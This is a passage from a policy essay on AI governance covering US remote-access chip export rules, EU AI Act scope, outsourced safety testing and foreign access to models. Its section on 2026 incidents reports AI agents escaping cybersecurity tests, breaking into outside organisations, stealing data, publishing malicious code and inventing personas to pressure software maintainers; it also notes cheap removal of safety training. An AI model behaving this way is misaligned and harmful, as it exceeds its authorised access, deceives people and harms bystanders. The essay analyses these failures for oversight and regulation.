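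The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that are "linked", meaning networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s at each of three sites. Each site provides about 11 million TPP, just under the threshold, but if the sites are linked the total is 33 million. Training one model across all three requires the chips to keep exchanging updates, and a connection good enough for that makes the sites look much more like a unified whole. It is less clear how the rule applies if three unrelated operators own the sites and only the customer's software connects them. The operators might not know about one another, in which case none would have the required knowledge.

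For the rule to apply, the customer or its ultimate parent must be headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, as under the 2023 test. The rule covers direct and indirect access, and computing power provided "to or for" such a company. The word "for" should cover a Singaporean contractor that carries out a training run on a Chinese developer's orders. The rule's coverage of a joint venture in which a Chinese company holds a third of the shares is less certain, because the venture may have no Chinese ultimate parent.

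This test is separate from the Affiliates Rule, which extends restrictions on companies named on US government lists to their affiliates. BIS has suspended that rule until 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026). The suspension does not affect section 744.24.

**Later changes of use.** Suppose the Johor company bought its chips to serve Malaysian banks, honestly told the supplier so, and took on the Shanghai developer a year later. The company itself would now need a licence. American law applies because the export regulations treat a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a "transfer (in-country)", even if nobody moves the chips. Without this provision, a data centre could obtain chips for an innocent purpose and change their use the next day. The rule also has no *de minimis* exception, the usual allowance for foreign-made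 products with a small share of American content, so the company would need a licence even if the chips were built into a Malaysian server.

**Existing customers.** Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". This is milder than a penalty for breaking the law, perhaps because an operator that carries on has received no new chips and has not changed how the old ones are used. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legality of earlier deployments "significant but contestable". An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion would have good reason to contest them.

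No licence is needed for "commercial recommender systems", which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media. The exemption depends on how the customer uses the chips, and a company could rank videos on them one week and train a language model the next. An operator that relies on the exemption will therefore need some way to tell which of these the customer is doing. BIS reviews all other licence applications case by case, with no presumption of refusal.

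Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers these countries to present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, which Stan describes as monthly reports. Exempt companies must still comply with section 744.24, so an American cloud company in Johor can receive chips without a country licence but cannot freely rent 5,000 of them to a customer in Shanghai. A separate part of the rule tightens the checks that foreign chip factories must make on chip designers from restricted countries.

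Section 744.24 restricts exports and transfers abroad, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips that remain in Virginia. It also does not stop an American or French developer from training in Malaysia to avoid a licensing law at home, because the headquarters test covers only companies from particular countries, which do not include the United States or France.

### The end of the control on model weights

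The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on exporting model weights. BIS had never enforced that control, so repealing it changed little in practice. But American law now focuses on access to chips, with no general licence requirement for exporting the models trained on them.

Suppose the Johor company trains a model on its own 5,000 chips and sells the weights to the Shanghai developer. If the developer ordered the training, the company arguably provided the computing power "for" the developer, and section 744.24 applies. If the company trained the model for its own business and found a Chinese buyer afterwards, the section probably does not apply, even though the buyer gets the same weights. The sale also needs no licence under the control on model weights, which has been repealed.

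The US government can still restrict particular models, as it did in June 2026 with two of Anthropic's. It would have much less power over a model that a Malaysian company trained in Malaysia. The control on model weights would have been hard to enforce, though, because people can copy weights over a network without going through customs. It also left out openly published models, which anyone in Shanghai can download.

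### What 12 million TPP can train

BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with. Nvidia rates the server version of the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). The TPP is the same in 8-bit arithmetic because the chip is twice as fast but the numbers are half as long. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800).

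Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. If they achieve 40% of their maximum speed, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second:

760 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17

At that rate, a training run takes just over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, the point at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and ten and a half years to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York.

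| H100s rented | Aggregate TPP | Above the threshold? | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 11.9 million | No | 13 months | 10.7 years |
| 5,000 | 79 million | Yes | 2 months | 19 months |
| 10,000 | 158 million | Yes | 4 weeks | 10 months |
| 50,000 | 790 million | Yes | 6 days | 2 months |

A developer could roughly halve these times by training in 8-bit arithmetic. Newer chips make little difference to the times, because a faster chip has a higher TPP, so a data centre reaches the threshold with fewer chips.

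The threshold is thus low enough to rule out frontier training at a single site without a licence, because no developer would wait ten years for a model that competitors can build in a few months. The permitted amount still has other uses. In a month, 750 H100s can perform about 8 × 10^23 operations, enough to train a small model or adapt a large one published by someone else. They can also answer many users' questions.

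BIS has treated larger quantities as harmless in the past. The Diffusion Rule had an exception for small shipments of up to 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year, according to Faegre Drinker (2025), or about 1,700 H100s. This suggests that the new threshold is fairly strict, though the comparison is loose because the exception limited how many chips a buyer could receive in a year, while the new threshold limits how much computing power Chinese customers can use at once.

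Because TPP measures speed, the threshold also works differently from those in the EU and California. A company that rents 10,000 H100s for one afternoon is above it, although it performs far fewer operations than one that rents 750 for a year. EU and California regulators have to estimate how much computation went into a finished model, but an exporter needs to know only how many chips the data centre will make available and to whom, which it can find out before training starts.

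### How much computing power is at stake

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, estimates how different American policies would affect China's supply of computing power. It compares the total computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies, and considers two scenarios.

In the first scenario, President Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent American computing power through the large US cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the restrictions on remote access, stop chip smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200 exports to China. Rhodium considers closing the unregulated channels a precondition for a coherent policy in either scenario. The results for 2030 also depend on whether China manages to expand its own chip production.

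| Scenario | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chip production stays weak | In 2030, if Chinese chip production grows strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through US cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

In 2027, for every 84 units of computing power in the United States, Chinese companies would have 12 in the first scenario and 7 in the second, a reduction of about 40% if American capacity is the same in both. This reduction is not due to the remote access rule alone, because the second scenario also includes action against smuggling and an end to H200 sales. Rhodium's headline figures do not separate the effects of the three measures.

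Rhodium thinks a muddled outcome between the two scenarios is most likely, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree. If BIS enforced a rule half-heartedly, the real figures would fall somewhere between those of the two scenarios. Case-by-case licence review also gives officials wide discretion to move towards the first scenario without changing the regulations.

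### Objections and replies

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, has been the best-known opponent of tighter controls. He and others in the industry argue that the controls push China to build its own chips sooner, and that the United States should instead keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. Renting fits this argument because a Chinese company that rents chips from an American cloud company can lose access immediately, while one that owns its chips can keep using them whatever the US government decides.

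Supporters of the controls can reply that Beijing is already trying to do without American chips, so leniency may not create much dependence. The leverage also applies only to future work. If the United States cuts off a tenant after its training run ends, the tenant still has the weights.

Rhodium's figures allow a rough test of the self-reliance argument. The assumption most favourable to the argument is that Huang is entirely right, and strict enforcement causes Chinese chip production to grow strongly while continued renting would have kept it weak. In that case, the American advantage in 2030 is fivefold under either policy, although strict enforcement gives the United States a bigger lead in 2027. If Chinese production would have turned out the same under both policies, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in 2030 as well.

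People disagree about how much the temporary lead is worth because they disagree about how AI will develop. Anthropic and many advocates of strict controls expect that AI systems will soon be able to build their own successors without human help, and that whoever gets there first could gain a decisive lead. On that view, an advantage in 2027 matters more than one in 2030. Huang and others see this as another step in AI's normal development. Rhodium adds that people who want legal speed limits on American developers have another reason to support the controls, because the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. Renting computing power abroad would then undermine the American limits even if every American company obeyed them.

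Politicians have mostly presented the rule more simply. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed it in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as "closing dangerous export control loopholes China has been exploiting for years". The word "exploiting" is misleading if it suggests that renting was illegal, because BIS's own published opinions had allowed it.

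The objection from third countries is harder to answer on the public evidence. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS published no country-by-country evidence for choosing these five. Singapore is a centre for technology distribution, and Malaysia and Thailand have large electronics industries, but this does not show that their governments tolerate illegal shipments. The article also raises the question of how much of the problem BIS could have solved by enforcing its existing rules better. BIS may have good evidence from its summer review that it does not want to publish, but the Indonesian or Brazilian government still cannot check the case against it or learn what it would have to do to get off the list.

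The rules also burden companies unevenly. A Malaysian company that wants chips for Malaysian hospitals now has to wait for an American licence, while an American competitor in the same industrial park can receive them based on the exporter's reports. Both must find out who ultimately owns their customers and how much computing power each customer uses. A reasonable argument for the difference is that US authorities can inspect and punish an American parent company much more easily than a foreign one. But the difference also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage, and host governments may well suspect that this was part of the purpose.

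BIS has warned that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. These threats give a host government a reason to supervise its data centres, but the government would be enforcing a restriction it did not write, against customers who may not be breaking any of its laws.

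## Dangerous testing by partners abroad

Tests are easier to move abroad than training because they need far fewer chips. Under American rules, data centres can rent Chinese companies up to about 760 H100s without a licence, a limit that would barely hinder a test.

### Why a test can do harm

Testers find out whether a model can break into computers by telling it to break into one. They often switch off the filters and monitoring that protect the public product, because those would hide what the model itself can do. The target is supposed to be a mock-up on a closed network. If the network is actually open, a capable model with few safeguards can reach real systems. Biological tests carry another danger, because a record of which instructions worked in the laboratory could help someone make a pathogen.

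Suppose country A allows tests of hacking ability only in sealed facilities that its inspectors have approved. A developer there could send its model to a contractor in country B, which has no such law. Moving the test abroad makes A's residents no safer, because an agent that escapes in B can reach a hospital's computers in A within seconds.

Country A might also require an independent test before release. The developer then has a reason to pick an evaluator in B that rarely finds problems. A's regulator can receive a favourable report even from an honest evaluator if the developer gives that evaluator only two days, an older version of the model or no information about earlier incidents.

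### The incidents of 2026

Between April and July 2026, agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) from three developers left cybersecurity tests and entered other organisations' systems. Tests run by a British government institute also affected outsiders that summer.

| Developer of the model | When | Who ran the tests | Who was affected outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | OpenAI, on its own research infrastructure | Hugging Face, and an application on the cloud platform Modal |
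| Anthropic | From April | Anthropic, using test environments from its contractor Irregular | Three organisations |
| Google | May | Irregular | Three companies |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | From 25 July | The UK's AI Security Institute | Volunteers on a public software project and other individuals |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in as internal evaluations, and no contractor ran them. The agents took limited private data and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging. In late May, one OpenAI team had seen an agent break the rules by reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand the wider problem, and the tests resumed. A warning can get lost even more easily between a developer and a contractor in another country.

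Anthropic's three incidents involved a contractor, Irregular. Anthropic found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the most serious incident, a model obtained several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. Another model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, but it was still arranging an outside review when it published.

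Google confirmed its three incidents on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's model stopped once it identified the companies as real. It also cites an unnamed source who said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

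The incidents are good evidence that splitting a test between two companies can cause accidents. But neither Anthropic's report nor the statements from Google and Irregular name the country where the tests ran, so the incidents are no evidence that anyone moved a test abroad to escape a rule.

The British tests did cross a border, because a British government institute was examining models from American companies. ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026) covered the tests in English, and 吕's *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控* (2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives the detailed figures. The institute ran 122 tests. In 10 of them, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet. Staff recorded 19 such events, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a public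 software project and invented several people to press the maintainers to accept it, but a human reviewer refused.

The institute stressed that nothing had escaped. It had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the developers' safety filters, which it considers standard practice in such tests. Nobody was evading a rule in this case either, but a respected public evaluator still exposed strangers to an attack.

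The dates also suggest a gap in how developers warn their evaluators. Anthropic stopped its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The British institute began testing one of the same models on 25 July. Anthropic's account of whom it notified, on 27 July, lists Irregular and the affected organisations but not the institute.

### The EU AI Act's exclusions for research and testing

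The EU's AI Act has two exclusions that could cover such tests. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Under Recital 25 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), this pre-market exclusion covers "product-oriented" work, so companies as well as universities can rely on it.

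Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions" from the Act. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A hospital trial of diagnostic software on patients clearly fits this definition. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, which deals with medical AI, suggests that purely technical checks may still count as development. It also lists offshore deployment as a hypothetical way around the Act.

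An agent that moves from a mock network into Hugging Face's systems fits the Act's definition of a real-world test poorly, because nobody planned a trial there and the developer did not intend to break into the company. The Act would then cover a carefully planned field trial but not a laboratory test that went wrong. That seems backwards and is a good argument for amending the Act, but the present wording favours the developers. The British institute's use of the live internet comes closer to a real-world test, although the institute was measuring dangerous abilities rather than checking a product against EU requirements.

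The European Commission told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower account (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The official said "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

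These positions are hard to reconcile. If the duties bind a provider from the start of training, the Commission should not have to wait for an escape before acting. The lifecycle claim is strongest for a model that the provider later sells in Europe, since the Commission can then ask how the provider managed the model's risks during development. It is weaker for a model that is never sold, such as the internal-only research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

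Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, sees no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around the moment of release. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the Commission has the powers it needs. But he cites its power to restrict or recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market", which leaves open the hardest case, a model that has not been placed there. Practitioners had anticipated the problem. *Applicability of EU's AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions* (Bertuzzi, 2025) listed the development phase among the unsettled points more than a year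 before the incidents.

Apollo Research suggests another way for the Commission to apply the Act. Article 2(8) excludes only what happens before a system goes into service, and on Apollo's reading a developer can put a system into service by using it internally. The Act would then cover tests run after staff had started using the system. Apollo also argues that the Act could cover a foreign developer that gives its European staff the output of an internal system running abroad. Neither argument helps much if a Californian company has an unreleased model tested in Singapore and only its Californian staff use the model or see the results.

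The official's approach would cover that Singapore test if the agent broke into a company in Lyon, but not if the same negligence let it break into one in São Paulo. Moving a test out of Europe would not protect a developer once there were European victims, but the Commission could act only after the damage was done.

### The investigations so far

By September the Commission had sent providers its first formal requests for information, which covered security, outside testing and monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot leave. According to Euronews, OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

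Soares adds that OpenAI failed to submit a report, required under the Act, on a separate incident in May, when its models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. The Commission treated that report as compulsory, so it has in effect already applied the Act to a testing accident.

The latest account, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on 6 December, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It has not found that either company broke the Act.

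American authorities and litigants have relied on laws that apply regardless of when a model reaches the market. Bot Mutiny reports that the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from both companies in October, and that a nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit meritless. A ban on hacking has an advantage over the AI Act here because it applies whether the intruder was a product or an experiment, though prosecutors may struggle to prove intent when no human chose the target.

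### How evaluators abroad get access

Evaluators mostly get access by agreement with the developer, so the developer sets the terms. Irregular supplies test environments and helps to run them. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, was to receive all the transcripts of Anthropic's incidents and limited access to the models. The British institute worked with model versions whose filters it could turn off.

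A developer can also limit what outside reviewers examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Many of the key events fell in that week, and the two organisations still produced a 91-page analysis. But OpenAI's own timeline puts the first unauthorised internet access on 26 May, six weeks before the review period began, and by 19 July, six days after it ended, the agents had administrator control of one of OpenAI's internal computing clusters.

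Government institutes in other countries are no better protected if their access is voluntary. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the British institute would not get to test new models from the two companies. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The institute had published its findings about both companies' models in August. The timing does not prove a connection, but an evaluator with no legal right to access has to consider whether it will lose that access if it publishes a damaging report.

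### When a regulator could accept a foreign result

Refusing all foreign tests would be a mistake, because few organisations can do this work well and repeating a dangerous test in every country multiplies the danger. The AI Act requires models with systemic risk to be evaluated but does not specify where the evaluator must be. A regulator that accepts foreign results still needs information that a summary usually leaves out.

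A regulator deciding whether to allow a release needs to know which model and version the evaluator tested and which safeguards were active. The British institute cautioned that its test conditions did not match those of the public product. The regulator would therefore want one test with the filters on and another with them off.

The number of runs matters as much. Agents misbehaved in about 8% of the British runs. If an evaluator repeated that test only ten times, with the same independent risk in each run, it would have a 43% chance of seeing no misbehaviour (0.918^10 ≈ 0.43). With 50 runs, the chance falls to just over 1%. Anthropic's review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The two rates are not comparable, because the institute deliberately allowed internet access and counted any unauthorised action. But a regulator who saw only the percentages might think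 one set of models was nearly 2,000 times safer.

The regulator also needs the transcripts and logs, a statement of what the developer put off limits, and details of who paid. A confidentiality clause could keep these from the regulator if it lets the developer veto disclosure, which would leave the regulator in much the same position as an intelligence inspector under the third-party rule. The simplest solution is to let developers rely on a test only if they consent to disclosure in advance. The regulator could then have a trusted laboratory repeat a sample of the runs.

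Under a 1981 decision of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, members accept chemical safety studies from each other's laboratories if the work followed agreed methods and good laboratory practice. National authorities inspect laboratories for compliance with that practice. The system depends on methods that stay stable for years. AI evaluators do not yet have such methods, and models change every few months, so for now a regulator would have to judge each laboratory and each test separately.

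### The pause on virus research

Virologists have already debated moving hazardous experiments abroad. On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped funding new experiments, often called "gain-of-function" research, that were expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. The pause applied only to federal money, so laboratories with private or foreign funding could lawfully continue, though officials asked everyone in the field to stop voluntarily. Case-by-case review replaced the pause in December 2017.

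The dispute over foreign work concerns a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, which passed about $600,000 to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Because the funding was American, doing the work in Wuhan did not exempt it from the pause. In 2016 NIH staff asked whether the grant's experiments, which combined parts of different bat coronaviruses, fell under the pause. EcoHealth argued that they did not. NIH agreed, on condition that EcoHealth stop and report at once if a new virus grew more than ten times as well as the original.

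People still disagree about that decision. NIH officials said the work fell outside the pause's definition, while critics such as the molecular biologist Richard Ebright considered it the kind of research the pause was meant to stop. In 2021 NIH told Congress that some mice infected with a combined virus had become sicker than those given the original, and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. EcoHealth said it had reported the result in 2018. None of this shows that the grant caused the COVID-19 pandemic. NIH says the viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the virus that causes COVID-19 to have turned into it.

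NIH later asked for the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks, but EcoHealth could not obtain them. In a 2023 audit, the US health department's inspector general criticised both NIH's and EcoHealth's monitoring. NIH had set a precise limit on growth but could not check the original records to see whether the laboratory had kept to it. An AI regulator that approves a foreign test on condition that the agent stay offline would have the same difficulty if the contractor kept the logs.

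President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, directed agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, such as China and Iran, and in other countries without adequate oversight. Recipients of federal research money must also certify that they do not run, join or fund such work abroad in breach of the order's policies, and violators can lose federal life-sciences grants for up to five years. The certification covers a partner's experiment even if it receives no federal money. Many virologists objected that the order's definition was so vague that it could cover ordinary research on infectious diseases.

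AI regulators could adopt the certification, but they would need a different penalty. Frontier developers pay for most of their own testing, so the threat of losing a federal grant would not deter them as it deters a university. For work without federal funding, the order only told officials to draw up a strategy and propose legislation where they lacked authority.

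## Serving users through foreign affiliates and resellers

Rules and company policies often restrict who may use a model once it is on sale. Most customers of frontier developers send questions over a network to a data centre and never hold the model's weights. The developer can usually tell which country a request comes from, but it has much more trouble finding out who owns the customer or who will read the answers.

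As with rented chips, serving a model abroad sends only data across the border. If an American developer refuses to serve a company in Shanghai, the company's Singapore subsidiary might open an account in its own name and use it to do work for the whole group. A reseller can buy access and sell it to people the developer never deals with. A cloud company may host the model under licence and sign up its own customers, so the developer knows only what the cloud company passes on about them.

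### The Singapore subsidiaries

In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed to the *Financial Times* that they had supplied AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of companies it accuses of links to China's military. The Pentagon had named Alibaba and Baidu a month earlier, according to The Business Times' *US says BYD, Baidu, Alibaba and other tech giants are aiding China's military* (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* reports that Alibaba has asked a US court to take it off the list and calls the designation "arbitrary and capricious".

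The sales broke no American law. The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026) explains that export controls apply to particular entities and places, and Singapore was not a restricted place for this purpose. The 1260H list does not itself forbid American companies to sell AI services to listed companies. The sales were also consistent with BIS's old view that remote use is not an export, and the November rule only narrows that view, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The rule covers the supply of computing power, so it probably does not apply to a subsidiary that only buys a model's answers.

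OpenAI said that it does not offer its models in China, but lets certain Chinese-owned companies use them in countries where it can apply safeguards and watch for misuse. It considers more than a company's origin, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026). Google said that its services were available in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that prohibit distillation, and that geographical restrictions alone cannot prevent distillation because sophisticated users get around them.

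In June, OpenAI had already suspended access for users affiliated with one of these customers, Alibaba, because it suspected distillation, and it told the US government. It disclosed the suspension after the newspaper contacted it, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. The episode somewhat supports OpenAI's argument that it can supervise a customer it knows by name. But a suspension does not recover the answers a customer has already collected, and the customer can still use them for distillation.

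Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the most advanced models should not be available to companies based in China, wherever they connect from. Such a rule would treat models like chips. Under the headquarters test of 2023, an American company needs a licence to sell an advanced chip to Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, yet it can sell that subsidiary access to a model trained on thousands of such chips. This inconsistency is hard to defend if the aim is to slow Chinese AI development. The best objection to such a rule is that a subsidiary that cannot buy openly may turn to a reseller, and the developer would then be unable to track it.

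On the confirmed facts, OpenAI and Google allowed these sales under their own terms, although *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) calls the arrangement a "side door", which suggests evasion. Those facts do not establish that the parent companies' engineers in China used the models, or that anyone used them for military work.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

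Ten months earlier, on 4 September 2025, Anthropic had chosen a different test. It extended its ban on customers in unsupported regions, including China, to companies controlled from those regions through ownership, "regardless of where they operate". According to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), these include entities "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* listed Alibaba and Tencent among the companies the change could affect.

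Anthropic gave two main reasons. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and a subsidiary abroad may be unable to refuse. Subsidiaries could also use Anthropic's models to advance their own AI development, for instance through distillation, and to compete with American and allied companies. The second reason is partly commercial, since a developer wants to keep rivals from copying its product.

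The 50% figure can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose a Chinese company owns 70% of a holding company in Dubai, which owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore. Multiplying the stakes gives the Chinese company 42% of the Singapore firm, which is under the limit. A method that follows control down the chain would put the firm over the limit, because the Chinese company controls the Dubai company, which controls the Singapore firm. Anthropic's notice does not specify a method, but its broader wording about ownership structures that "subject them to control" probably covers this firm anyway. A joint venture in which a Chinese company holds exactly half is harder to classify.

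Enforcement has been difficult. In July 2026, people familiar with the matter said Chinese companies were still reaching Anthropic's model Claude through overseas subsidiaries and cloud providers, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. Unauthorised resellers are a separate problem. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* reports that Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found them advertising Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price, a discount that depends partly on fraud.

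Anthropic also told Congress in June that it believed Alibaba had created about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and generated more than 28.8 million interactions with Claude. That averages about 1,150 interactions per account, so the total would be much more noticeable than any one account's use. Alibaba has not commented, and the accusation remains unproved. If it is true, Alibaba deceived Anthropic, whereas OpenAI and Google knowingly made their sales in Singapore.

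Anthropic's rule is also only a contract term. The company can close an account that breaches it, but it cannot compel a company it has no contract with to disclose its shareholders, and it could drop the rule at any time. A statute with the same wording would let officials investigate ownership and punish false statements about it.

The US government has tried a third test, nationality. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that an export control directive required it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers instead of sorting them by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular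 frontier model. It warns that the restriction could extend to indirect use, such as when a company's internal software automatically sends a foreign employee's request to the model. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

The three tests produce different results for the same people:

| Test | Chinese company's office in Shanghai | Its wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore | Chinese citizen working for a Singaporean bank in Singapore |
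|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the user | No access | Access | Access |
| Majority ownership | No access | No access | Access |
| Nationality, as in the June directive | No access for foreign nationals | No access for foreign nationals | No access |

An ownership test best addresses the concern about Chinese companies, because it covers the subsidiary but not the bank. None of the tests handles resellers well. A Singaporean reseller with Singaporean owners and staff passes the first two tests whoever its customers are, unless the rule also requires it to check those customers.

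### Chinese models on American chips

The same kind of arrangement can bring a model to users whose government would prefer they not have it. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, and companies elsewhere run those weights in their own or rented data centres and charge for the answers. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen, 2026) reports that at least 16 providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon's Bedrock service, offer DeepSeek's latest model. China cannot make enough advanced chips even for its own companies, so much of the spread of Chinese models abroad depends on American chips.

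This hosting is lawful, and the November rule on remote access seems not to cover most of it. An American host that runs DeepSeek's weights for a hospital in Brazil, for example, is providing computing power to the hospital, not to a Chinese company. This is less certain if the host pays DeepSeek a share of the revenue, because BIS could argue that the host is running the model partly "for" DeepSeek. Bresnick notes that deployments of Chinese models bring their developers revenue.

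American companies disagreed about possible limits on these models in July 2026. Microsoft, OpenAI and the software company Replit signed an industry letter against a ban, but Anthropic did not. Replit's president told Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) that a ban would "create an awful precedent", and also welcomed the pressure that Chinese models put on prices.

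If Congress banned a published Chinese model, officials could order Amazon to stop offering it within a day, since Amazon is an American company with a great deal to lose. They would have less power over a host in Jakarta that accepts American customers, though they could go after its payments. They could do very little about an Ohio company that had downloaded the weights the previous year and ran them on its own machines. That company doesn't use a host, so no provider can see how it uses the model or cut off its access, and the Chinese developer can't switch off a copy it no longer controls. A court could still hold the developer responsible for publishing the model, if it can reach the developer.

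Modified copies make responsibility still harder to assign. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. That takes far less than one third of the compute used to train the original model, the European Commission's threshold for treating someone who modifies a model as a provider. A person can therefore remove the safeguards without taking on a provider's duties.

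Gomes argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative mostly drives their users to places where nobody monitors them. Gomes cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey shows that people break such bans, but not whether they would have used the tools more without one. The argument is more persuasive for models whose weights are already public than for models that have not yet been released.

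### The EU's rule on outputs

The EU's AI Act also covers cases where the model and its operator stay abroad and only the output reaches Europe. Article 2(1)(c), as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* page, applies the Act to providers and deployers in third countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". The Act defines a deployer as whoever uses an AI system under their own authority. Foreign public authorities have a separate, conditional exemption.

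Recital 22, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 22* page, explains the rule with an example of outsourcing. A company in the Union hires a company outside it for a task that a high-risk AI system will perform. The foreign company processes data lawfully collected in the Union and sends back the output. Nobody sells, puts into service or uses the system in the Union.

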